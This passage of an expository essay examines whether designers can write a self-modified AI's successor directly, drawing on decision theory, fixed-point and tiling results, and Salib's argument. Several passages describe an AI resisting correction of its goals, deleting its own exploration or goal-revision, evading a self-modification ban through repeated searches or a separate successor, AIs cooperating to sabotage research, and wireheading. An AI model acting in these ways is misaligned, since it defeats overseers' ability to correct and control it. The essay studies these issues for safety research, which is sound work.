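Suppose the designers finish their program at 5:00 and have predicted the successor, including its exception. Premises 1 and 2 hold for this one problem, because the successor's rule about the boxes fits on one line.

If they copy that line exactly, premise 3 also holds. The copy takes both boxes after a 6:00 scan, just as the successor would have done, and gets $1,000. But the designers could change the 7:00 in the exception to 5:00, because the new program starts then. Their program would then take only box B after a 6:00 scan and get $1,000,000. In that case premise 3 fails, because the already-modified system acts differently from the self-modified one and gets more money as a result. A plain one-boxer also gets $1,000,000, and it doesn't need a cut-off time.

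So the objection is right that self-modification is unnecessary here. The timing makes the objection even stronger, because an agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 is too late to get what its designers could have had at 5:00. But "write the modified AI instead" is still bad advice if it means copying the predicted successor, because that is the only one of these programs that loses money.

A designer who accepts CDT and would take both boxes herself can consistently write a program that takes one. At 5:00 both scans are still in the future, so the program she writes will affect the prediction. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein observe that, by CDT's own standard, it is best to pay a blackmailer who has already acted, but also best to build agents that refuse to pay.

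The designers' advantage comes entirely from acting earlier. Suppose the predictor studied the designers at 4:00, worked out what sort of program they would write, and filled box B or left it empty accordingly. The designers at 5:00 are in the position the agent was in at 7:00. If they reason causally, they conclude that the box is already full or empty and that taking both boxes will get their program $1,000 more. The predictor foresaw this, so their program gets only $1,000. It would get $1,000,000 only if the designers were the kind of people who write a program that takes only box B even after the prediction has been made.

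Premise 2 is also less secure outside this one problem. To write all of Son-of-CDT, designers would need a general method for working out what else would be different if an algorithm had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2015 that no fully satisfactory formalization of such a method existed, and Arbital describes the existing versions as incomplete. Arbital's account of Son-of-CDT also rests on what logical decision theorists generally think, rather than on a proof. Designers can predict what the successor would do when faced with two boxes or a clone, but they can't yet write down its general rule.

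### Blackmail with the original source code

The cut-off could do more damage outside Newcomb's problem, because anyone who obtained the agent's original source code could create a problem that began before the agent rewrote itself. Soares and Fallenstein show this with two blackmail cases.

In the *counterfactual blackmail* problem, a wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code, and can predict it perfectly, has made a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and won't release the virus unless quite sure that the AI will pay. If the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. The researcher foresees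 this and releases the virus. The researcher wouldn't release it against an agent that would refuse to pay, so a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the researcher got its code would make itself refuse.

In the *retro blackmail* problem, the researcher already has the AI's original source code. The AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher knows this. The AI would do best to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay. The researcher could deduce this from the original code and would not release the virus.

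A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher's decision depends on what a copy of the original code would do, and the agent treats that copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy would make itself refuse, the researcher won't release the virus, and the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that refuses will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent concludes that rewriting itself can't help and may cost it $50 million. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent pays.

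Soares and Fallenstein add that, under some models of the situation, the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the change that would have protected it. An earlier opportunity to change itself would not help, because even before the researcher had the code, the agent would regard any future copy of its original program as beyond its influence. They take this as a reason not to leave the choice of decision theory to a self-modifying system.

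Designers who predicted Son-of-CDT and copied it exactly would also copy its willingness to pay blackmail. If they instead wrote an agent that refuses from the start, that program would be the original source code, and a researcher who stole it would have no reason to blackmail the agent.

### Updateless decision theory and "Son of X"

A CDT agent can protect itself only from predictions that have not yet been made. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, aims to get the better results without the agent having to rewrite itself.

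First, the agent chooses a policy instead of a single action. It compares policies without taking its present observations into account, picks the best one, and then follows it given what it has observed. An agent that sees the virus therefore refuses, because refusing is the response that would have been best to have all along. Adding this to CDT is enough to handle counterfactual blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that the resulting agent would still pay in the retro case, because it still treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

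The second idea deals with the copy. When the agent considers refusing, it supposes that its decision algorithm would refuse wherever anyone runs it, including on the researcher's computer. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies the same reasoning to an agent called Fiona who receives a blackmail letter. When she imagines refusing, she imagines a world where nobody would have sent the letter. She has no reason to switch to CDT even for a moment, since she expects that an agent that switched would be blackmailed more often. The paper calls the theory reflectively stable "so far as we know" in fair problems. A *fair* problem, in Arbital's sense, is one where nothing about an agent's program affects the results except how the agent behaves or would behave.

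"Son of X" is a name for the program that an agent X would turn itself into. The researcher Scott Garrabrant, writing about UDT, found these successors unsatisfying for two reasons. First, they are opaque, because you have to work out what X would write and then what that program would do, and you usually understand the new program much less well than X. Second, they are unmotivated. Anyone with a good reason to like Son of X would describe it by that reason rather than as X's successor, and the arguments for X may not apply to Son of X. The warehouse engineers, for example, want a planner because it finds short routes, not because the slow planner would have replaced itself with it.

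A commenter replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. On this view, we need to study Son of X no more than anything else X will decide. The commenter agreed that the concept was unsatisfying in theory and that starting with a poor decision theory would have some disadvantages in the short term, but thought other problems in building safe AI were much more pressing.

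The reply is a reasonable defence of building X, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to write Son of X directly. If designers trust X, they can let it rewrite itself; otherwise, they have no reason to copy its choice. For CDT, the harm is also greater than the reply implies, because Son-of-CDT keeps its cut-off permanently. It will do badly on every problem that began before 7:00, however long afterwards the problem turns up.

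Garrabrant also proposed a connection between successors and UDT. An agent has trouble choosing a policy without taking account of facts it can calculate, such as the millionth digit of pi, because it might calculate them while choosing. He suggested giving the part that chooses very little computation. This part would pick a program for the agent to run once it had more computing power, and that program could respond to the results of harder calculations. An agent that writes the program for its more powerful later self is also producing its own successor, so Garrabrant concluded that the updateless version of X and Son of X are the same thing for an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself.

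Wei Dai thought it would be hard to decide how much computation the first stage should get. An agent given too little might make a terrible choice because its estimates were poor, while one given too much would learn facts that weakened its position in bargaining with other agents. Developers of rival AIs would each have an incentive to cut their own system's thinking short so that it could commit first. Acting early only helped the designers in the two-box example, but here it also means choosing with less knowledge.

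It is also uncertain whether an updateless agent would choose an updateless successor. *in defense of open minded udt* calls the claim that it would a conjecture, and probably a false one. An updateless evidential agent makes a different decision at each step, and its later decision may be correlated with facts that are uncorrelated with its earlier one. The earlier agent may therefore prefer not to leave the later one free to decide. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when several versions of UDT would preserve themselves. Until this is clearer, designers can't use Garrabrant's connection to predict successors in general.

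### Whether the successor can still be exploited

In 2018 Michael Cohen and Yudkowsky argued about whether the initial decision theory of a very capable AI matters. Cohen thought it more than 99% likely that humanity would be safe with a superintelligent CDT agent that had the right goals. He accepted that it would soon stop being a CDT agent, but he trusted whatever it would choose to become.

Yudkowsky answered with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If the second player is certain to refuse any offer below $9.99, a CDT agent offers $9.99, because one cent is better than nothing. An agent that uses logical decision theory can foresee this, so it has a reason to be a player who refuses. Yudkowsky claimed that the CDT agent's successors inherit the same weakness. When it designs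 a successor, the CDT agent treats the other player's refusals as a fact that no design could change, so the successor also offers $9.99. He thought designers might still be able to use a CDT agent for a limited task if they restricted what it thought about and did not let it modify itself freely.

Cohen asked why an AI with no rivals yet couldn't make itself unexploitable before any appeared. Yudkowsky replied that the CDT agent would expect a later rival to ignore the attempt. Cohen then asked how the rival would know which agents to treat as the CDT agent's successors. If it exploited every agent created after some CDT agent existed, it would have to exploit everyone, since some humans have reasoned causally. Singling out agents with similar goals would do little good, because that would include any AI with human-like goals. Singling out agents that a CDT agent or one of its successors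 had made on purpose wouldn't help either, because some AI developers are causal reasoners. On any of these definitions, the rival might also exploit a system whose designers had given it a better decision theory from the start. The problem would also not be fair, because the rival would treat agents according to their ancestry instead of their behaviour.

Yudkowsky responded that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents should arrive at fairly reliably, so a rival doesn't need to define a family of successors. Cohen disagreed, saying the successor "could be literally anything", depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expected. If a rival would treat some design fairly, he said, the CDT agent would build that design. Another participant pointed out that the rival would need to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide. Cohen also argued that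 the first very powerful AI could prevent rivals from being built, although he admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal.

Each of them seems to be right about a different kind of rival. If the rival bases its policy on the successor's code, the CDT agent's choice of code causally affects that policy, and the agent can build a successor that never offers more than $5 if the rival would accept that. This is the situation Cohen had in mind, and it works like the 8:00 scan. But if the rival has the original CDT program and bases its policy on what that program would choose to build, the agent will treat the policy as fixed and give in to it, as in retro blackmail.

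Which of these happens depends on what the rival knows about the initial system, and designers can't learn that by predicting the successor. If they write a system that uses logical decision theory from the start, the rival has no earlier CDT program to study, though it could still study the designers.

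## Whether the already-modified system would stay as written

If the engineers write and ship the fast planner themselves but the robot can still edit its own programs, it may later replace their planner with another. A perfect copy of the successor would go on to make the same modifications. Designers who want to stop predicting self-modification therefore have to write a system that won't modify itself again, or one whose later modifications don't matter to them.

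### Fixed points

Let $F(s, h)$ be the program that a system $s$ chooses to run next after a history $h$ of actions and observations. A program is a *fixed point* if

$$F(s, h) = s$$

for every history it can reach. Premise 1 of the objection refers to "the system that would result", as if the series of successors had a last member. If the series ends in a fixed point, designers can write that program and there is nothing further to predict.

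But the series of modifications need not end. A warehouse robot might switch between a summer planner and a winter planner forever if workers move the shelves twice a year. In a stranger case, if a powerful agent punished every program that didn't keep changing its code in a particular pattern, the best program would never stop modifying itself.

A *reflectively stable* system meets a looser condition. It may change its code but would not choose a successor that decides differently. A robot that swaps its planner for one that finds the same routes in half the time is not a fixed point, but it is reflectively stable. The engineers' predictions about its routes still hold, although anything they proved about the old code may not apply to the new code.

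Neither property makes a system good. A robot with the slow planner is a fixed point if it can't write to its own program memory, and Son-of-CDT would permanently keep its cut-off even though the cut-off leads to worse outcomes.

### An optimal agent has nothing to gain

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves that one ideal agent would be a fixed point. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will make the next choice. If policy $\pi$ chooses action $a'$ and next policy $\pi'$ after history $h$, its value is

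$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao).$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility of the history so far, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later utility count for less, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observation $o$ after action $a$. The optimal agent, $\pi^*$, always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

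Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is that $\pi^*$ will never choose to modify itself. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The environment has no access to the agent except through the agent's observations and actions.
2. The agent has enough computing power to evaluate these equations exactly.
3. The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then $\pi'$ would have to do better than $\pi^*$ after some possible next observation. Both policies have the same utility up to that point, so $\pi'$ would have to pick a better pair of action and next policy after that observation. But $\pi^*$ already picks the best pair after every history, so no such $\pi'$ exists.

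This agent can still learn. Hibbard makes improving the model $\rho$ part of the agent's definition, because an agent can't use its present model to judge a more accurate one in advance and has to learn from past observations. So $\pi^*$ is a fixed learner. If designers could build it, the objection would be right and they would never have to predict another modification, but building it would require a computer able to evaluate every possible future.

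Hibbard's third assumption prevents the agent from swapping its policy for a different one of equal value. The Gödel machine also requires a strict gain before it rewrites itself.

### How the agent judges its future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption about ties and examines how an agent must evaluate the future for self-modification to be harmless. In the paper's example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

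| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future | Uses it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Current | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Future | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent expects utility 1 at every step after the change, whatever happens on the board, and no other plan can beat that. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before even if it rewrites its policy, so it is indifferent to rewriting it and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, which its present utility function rates as worse, so it doesn't exploit the bug.

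For realistic agents that start with an optimal policy $\pi_1$, Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy $\pi_t$ satisfies

$$Q_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

where $Q_1$ is the expected utility of a choice according to the *original* utility function. After any modifications, the agent's choices are as good by its original standard as if it had never changed. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs depend on which modifications it has made. It also applies only to histories the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could be terrible in situations that will never come up.

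Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Their theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard's earlier result shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Optimal policies may still change their code, for example to run faster, but not in a way that reduces their utility.

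A self-modification that is harmless by the agent's original standard can still be bad for its designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. An agent designed to revise its goals as it learns will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops revising them. An agent may also remove its own exploration. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a random aisle on 1% of its trips, in case its map is out of date. If it expects these trips to take more time than they save, it has a reason to delete the code for them.

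If designers write the predicted successor and get its goals slightly wrong, it will keep the mistake if it is stable.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem also requires a perfect optimizer, and a nearly perfect one may not be nearly as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose initial choice falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ in expected discounted utility. Each step is worth between 0 and 1. They prove that by step $t$, the expected loss from then on can be at most

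$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

and that in the worst case an agent comes within a factor $\gamma$ of this. The first term grows exponentially with time. The second is the most utility that any agent could have left to lose.

This is because an agent that discounts the future gives little weight to a distant disaster. Let each delivery by the warehouse robot be worth 1 and let $\gamma$ be 0.99, so that the robot's whole future is worth at most 100. Suppose it considers a new planner that will work perfectly for 920 deliveries and then stop forever. Valued from the start, the deliveries it would lose are worth only $0.99^{920} \times 100$, or about 0.0096. A robot with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 might therefore install this planner, even though after 920 deliveries it would lose everything it could still have achieved.

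Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With the same $\epsilon$ and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the bound reaches its maximum after about 66 steps instead of about 917. A robot that can't modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best possible in every situation never gets worse this way.

Mistaken knowledge has a different effect. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, the optimizer can lose at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This limit holds however long it has been running, because it keeps choosing optimally by its slightly wrong utility function and won't adopt a policy that looks worse by that standard. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses at most 2 out of 100.

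A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to $\epsilon$, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For the same values, this comes to about 99.5 out of 100. The true worst case could be half that, which would still be a disaster.

These figures are for the worst case, so an agent of this kind might do better. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also note that someone who cared only about discounted utility would have nothing to worry about, since the loss, measured from the start, is never more than $\epsilon$. But designers often use a discount factor because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, even though they care what happens then. For them, a system that is almost optimal when they write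 it could become useless later.

### Why real systems have reasons to change

Hibbard explains why his proposition doesn't cover real agents. They can only approximate the best choice, so they can gain from better approximations. They are also part of their environment, which can alter them directly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Real agents may also need to act at random. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so a predictable player will lose.

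A limited agent also has trouble judging its own improvement, because it can't use its present computer to work out what it would conclude with a better one. Hibbard proposes that it learn a model of itself from experience. He cites Ferreira, who found an approximate relationship between a chess program's rating and how many moves ahead it searches, so one can estimate the strength of a deeper search before building it. But Hibbard can't prove that such an agent would keep to its designers' intentions as it changed. He suggests estimating the probability that it won't and making that probability as small as possible.

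Even a tiny change can mean that a designer's proof no longer covers everything an AI does. Suppose an AI's code includes a search for useful programs, which tests one program per iteration in a fixed order and stops after 100. Its designers have checked those 100 programs, proving that the search can't find a malicious program able to take over the whole system. More iterations give better results, so the AI changes the 100 to 1,000. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't cover the other 900 programs.

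Could the designers have predicted the change and written 1,000 themselves? They could, but the AI might then change their number too. Suppose that $n$ iterations save $\sqrt{n}$ seconds on a task and that each iteration takes 0.01 seconds. The net saving is

$$\sqrt{n} - 0.01n.$$

The saving is 9 seconds for 100 iterations, about 22 seconds for 1,000, and highest, at 25 seconds, for 2,500. If the AI cares only about this saving, 2,500 is the fixed point. Designers who knew these figures could write 2,500 at the start and try to prove that number safe. If they succeeded, the AI would have no reason to change it until someone installed a processor twice as fast. Each iteration would then take 0.005 seconds, and the best number would be 10,000.

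### Forbidding self-modification

The designers could instead keep the loop at 100 iterations and forbid the AI to change that number. The AI would still gain from more iterations, so only the rule would keep it from raising the number, and the rule is one more part of the system that can fail. The AI might also get around the rule without breaking it. It could run the search ten times, starting each run where the last one stopped, and test 1,000 programs without changing the loop.

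A more ambitious proposal is to keep the way an AI thinks fixed but let it learn without limit about solving problems. It could invent a new algorithm, but it couldn't rely on it without sufficient justification. This is attractive because designers would start with a safe, inflexible system that they understand and look for ways to make it more flexible, rather than having to make a flexible system safe afterwards.

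An AI that is banned from modifying itself but can write code can still build an improved version of itself as a separate AI and hand over its work. The original stays unchanged but no longer decides anything important. Even if it kept checking the new AI and couldn't switch the checks off, it would often be unable to tell whether a smarter AI was behaving correctly, so it would be little better placed than a human supervisor. Stricter checks would also take away much of an AI's ability to learn, because it could never trust a method for having worked in the past.

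Hibbard reaches a similar conclusion about a narrower ban. Designers can exclude every action that explicitly modifies the agent's program, but the agent might create other agents that modify it, which he compares to brain surgery. He thinks such actions are too complex and subtle for a simple filter to catch, so designers have to remove the motive for them. The ban is therefore reliable only if the system is already close to a fixed point.

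A ban is much easier to enforce on a system with few abilities. If a warehouse robot can only drive, turn and lift, and its planner is in read-only memory, it can't write a new planner or build another robot.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

If designers do let a system change itself, they might require a proof for each change, as Amin proposes. Mathematical logic creates a problem for this approach, and researchers study it under the name of tiling. According to the forum entry *tiling agents*, an agent *tiles* if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

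*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows the difficulty with a toy model. Someone either asks a program X whether it would like some chocolate, or shows it the source code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor *they* accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can find out whether any given statement is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

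It is easy to write a winner that accepts chocolate and rejects every successor, but it can never improve. Another winner accepts only programs whose source code is identical to its own, so it would reject a copy of itself with one variable renamed.

The natural solution is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA proves only true statements, this X is a winner. But it won't accept itself, for the following reason:

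1. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate. If X is a winner, X doesn't accept N.
2. X accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner, so PA doesn't prove that N is a winner.
3. An inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement. Since there is a statement that PA doesn't prove, PA is consistent.

PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so if it could prove that X is a winner, it could also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this kind. X therefore never gets the proof it needs, and it refuses an exact copy of itself.

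This is an instance of the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their paper on tiling agents. An agent that relies on proofs in some formal system generally can't prove within that system that another agent relying on proofs in the same system will be right. The name comes from Löb's theorem, by which PA proves S whenever it proves "if PA proves S, then S". PA can therefore prove that any PA proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement.

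Löb's theorem also rules out an obvious repair, in which X accepts Y if PA proves the statement S, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This X accepts itself, since S is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program. If PA proves S, then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, S is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S whatever program Y is, so X would accept even a program that says no to chocolate.

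One version that works counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA proves only true statements, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and the same argument applies to every further step. X accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. A related rule from the same discussion is to accept Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that X would refuse.

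The obstacle gives the objection some support. Anyone who believes that PA proves only true statements can see that the program requiring a proof of winning is a winner, even though PA can't prove it. Designers can therefore write a copy of that program directly, although the program itself would not install one. A system that relied on its proofs would also never reach some successors that its designers could safely write.

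It is less clear how much the obstacle matters for AI that doesn't work by proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, and the results Demski and colleagues sketch are for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Designers would have less to predict if capable AIs generally preferred to stay as they were. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard argument that a much more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous to humans. He thinks it would be dangerous to a less capable AI for the same reasons, even one that had created it.

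He imagines a paper clip maker, AI1, deciding whether to build a more capable AI2. If AI2 gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, it will compete with AI1 for metal and probably win. AI1 might avoid this by giving both systems a single shared objective, or by retraining itself to become AI2. But a trained system doesn't always end up valuing what its training rewarded. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal, while AI2 may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that. AI1 would then see AI2's casting as a waste of metal. AI1 can't simply copy its own goal into AI2, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

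Experiments have shown this kind of mismatch on a small scale. Salib describes an AI that received rewards for opening locked chests, each of which took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

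Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making an improved version share its goals. He considers recognizing the danger the easiest and ensuring shared goals the hardest, because most people can understand the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. He therefore expects AIs of roughly human ability to stop improving themselves until they have solved that problem. People might keep improving them anyway, though he suggests that the AIs could cooperate to sabotage that research.

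The best reply is that an AI can improve itself without putting a new mind in charge. It can acquire a better model of the world, run more copies of itself, build faster processors, or train narrow systems to do particular jobs. Salib discusses some of these possibilities. He argues that a copy would compete with the original if the AI's goal were to maximize the metal that *it* bends, and he expects most AIs to have self-referring goals like this. He accepts that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement, but says the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice. He adds that running much faster might give the AI new goals.

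These answers don't help with small changes to code. An AI that raises its search limit from 100 iterations to 2,500 doesn't need a factory or create a rival, and the change has no obvious effect on its goals. The AI could share all of Salib's worries and still make this change, which would leave the designers' safety proof out of date. His argument is a better reason to expect AIs to avoid retraining themselves from scratch than to expect them to stay exactly as written.

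Another reply is that the AIs that improve themselves will be the ones that don't care about keeping their present goals. Salib answers that an AI needs some understanding of its goals to improve itself deliberately, and that this understanding is enough for it to recognize the danger that improvement might change them. But an AI could recognize that possibility and not care, and his argument works only if it cares.

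An AI that did mind its values changing would face the same problem as its designers, because it would have to predict what it would want after a modification before making it. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib (posting as petersalib) wrote that an AI might be able to predict a change in its values just before it happened and stop there, but he wasn't sure. If it went too far, the modified AI would not want to change back.

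### What designers would still have to predict

Once the engineers have written the fast planner, they no longer need to know what the robot would have replaced the slow one with. They still need to know whether the robot could later have reason to replace theirs and, if it can reach the warehouse's main computer, whether it might set up another planner there and take its routes from that. They also need to know what a technician or a hardware fault could change, and whether the robot would let the engineers correct a mistake in its goals.

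The designers can again rely on a general property, such as that the robot accepts only planners that avoid walls, if nothing else can replace its planner. Similarly, if they can prove the search loop safe for every number of iterations up to 10,000, the proof still holds when the AI moves from 100 to 2,500, and then to 10,000 when the faster processor arrives.

The designers do have to choose a wide enough range for their proof. If someone later installs a processor ten times as fast, the best number of iterations becomes 250,000, and designers who didn't expect such a processor would have had no reason to extend the proof that far.

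## Situations the designers did not foresee

A processor ten times as fast as expected is easy to plan for, because the designers already have a formula for the best number of iterations and lack only the processor's speed. The main reply to the objection concerns surprises for which nobody has a formula.

### The successor depends on what the system observes

Designers can't write the successor in advance because how a system modifies itself depends on what it observes. In the notation used for fixed points, the robot's next program is $F(s, h)$, where $s$ is its present program and $h$ is its history of actions and observations. The engineers wrote the first $s$, but even if they understand $F$ perfectly, they don't know $h$ in advance, so they can't work out which planner the robot will end up with.

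The same point applies to learning in general. If designers knew everything a system would observe, they could write in the conclusions themselves, and there would be no point in having it learn.

To predict what the robot's planner will be like in a year, the engineers would have to predict what the robot will see, what code it will write in response, which routes that code will choose, and how those routes will change what the robot sees next. For example, if the robot starts using an aisle where workers used to leave empty pallets, the workers will leave them somewhere else, and the next planner will have to deal with pallets there.

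Thórisson and colleagues write that a hand-written system is "likely to fail in unpredictable ways" if its environment is prone to unpredictable change, however minor. They also expect a successful system of the kind they favour to contain far more code it wrote itself than code its designers gave it, most likely several hundred times as much.

"However minor" seems too strong. An engineer can write a rule by hand that makes a robot slow down near anything it can't identify, and the robot will then cope with many objects nobody listed. But the rule works only because slowing down is sensible whatever the object is. When the right response depends on what the object is, the robot or a person has to find that out first.

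### Counting the planners

Suppose the engineers list 30 yes-or-no features that a warehouse might have, such as ramps, a cold store, or one-way traffic in narrow aisles. If the features are independent and every combination needs its own planner, the engineers need

$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

planners. At one planner a second, writing them would take 34 years, and each further feature would double the work.

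The task is easier than this number makes it look. If the robot can deal with each feature separately, for example by slowing down on ramps whatever else is in the building, a single planner with 30 rules covers all 1.07 billion combinations. If features also interact in pairs, the designers have 435 pairs to check, which is tedious but possible. So a large number of combinations doesn't defeat the objection by itself.

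A feature missing from the list is a more serious problem. Suppose the customer hangs heavy plastic strips across the doorway of the cold store to keep the cold in. Forklifts push through them, but the robot's laser detects a solid surface. All 1.07 billion planners would treat the doorway as blocked. An engineer could have added a rule for plastic strips in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them.

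The engineers can write a rule for everything they haven't thought of, such as "if there is no route, stop and call a person". They can write that rule without foreseeing the plastic strips. It may be all that safety requires, but the robot still can't get into the cold store.

### Writing a fixed learner instead

The objector can rightly reply that designers don't have to foresee the strips or let the robot rewrite its code. They can program the robot to occasionally nudge a possible obstacle at very low speed, record how long it took to get through, and use the recorded times to plan its routes. This robot is a fixed learner, meaning that it learns without changing its code. Since a fixed interpreter can run any self-modifying program as data, some fixed learner can always do what a self-modifying program does.

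In that case, the designers have written the procedure but not its result. They finish before anyone knows whether the building has plastic strips, and the robot learns the route through the cold store from its own experience. The objector can still say that the robot need not change its code, but has given up the claim that designers can write the modified AI instead.

The robot needs to change its code, and not just its stored state, when the designers left no room in the stored state for the kind of fact that turns out to matter. Suppose its map can mark each square only as "open" or "blocked", and a fixed rule marks a square as blocked whenever the laser detects a surface there. The robot could watch a thousand forklifts drive through the strips and the map would still mark the doorway as "blocked". To get through, the robot would have to change the rule. But if the map stored a travel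 time for each square, which the robot could update by trying the doorway, changing the stored state would be enough.

Thórisson and colleagues give the similar example of C4.5, an algorithm that learns to classify things from data. It builds a new classifier, but it can't adapt when its environment starts to produce inputs outside the limits its programmer set.

Designers could avoid such limits by letting the stored state hold whole programs, as a fixed interpreter does. Speed is a separate reason to change code. Thórisson and colleagues note that a late answer may be as useless as a wrong one. For example, a planner made for the building may find a route in time when a general planner that consults a map does not.

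The engineers also have a reason to prefer the more limited robot, because a robot that can change the rule "a surface means blocked" can change it wrongly and drive into a real wall. If the cold store holds only a few pallets of ice cream, they might reasonably decide that the robot should never enter it.

### An AI that assumes it has no rivals

*Naive Decision Theory* discusses a more extreme case of a fixed assumption. The proposal to choose one best program at the start assumed that no other agent in the universe could modify itself. One supporter thought it reasonable to expect one or two million years before the AI had to deal with any rival. In the meantime, the AI could grow and work out a better decision theory when it had time to spare.

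A commenter in that discussion replied that if designers code this assumption into an AI, it won't believe in other players even when it sees them. In the commenter's example, the AI keeps building beautiful gardens while alien ships circle overhead, and if people ask it to build some guns, it concludes that they are recommending a worse strategy.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains why. If $R$ is the claim that rivals exist and $e$ is what the AI has seen, then

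$$P(R \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid R)\, P(R)}{P(e)}.$$

If $P(R)$ is exactly zero, the updated probability is also zero for any evidence the AI considered possible. But if $P(R)$ is one in a million, and the AI then sees evidence a billion times more likely if there are rivals than if there are none, the updated probability is about 99.9%.

The ability to rewrite itself would not necessarily help the AI that starts by assigning rivals zero probability. If it judges rewrites by its present beliefs, it will see no benefit in a program that is better only against rivals, and it will rate that program below its current one if the new program takes extra resources to run. Self-modification is therefore useful in an unforeseen situation only if the part of the system that judges modifications can detect that something unforeseen has happened.

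In this case the designers could have solved the problem at the start. Another participant pointed out that the assumption was unnecessary, because the AI's probability model could include the possibility of meeting another AI. But this works only for possibilities somebody has thought of, or that the model is general enough to express anyway.

Designers could go further and build an AI that treats all its assumptions as open to revision. A participant who favoured this admitted that such an AI would be hard to predict. Even its confidence in mathematical proof would rest on experience, and it might "go insane" as it stopped trusting the assumptions behind its reasoning. The engineers have a milder version of this problem when they decide how much of its planner the robot may revise.

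### New to the system or new to its developers

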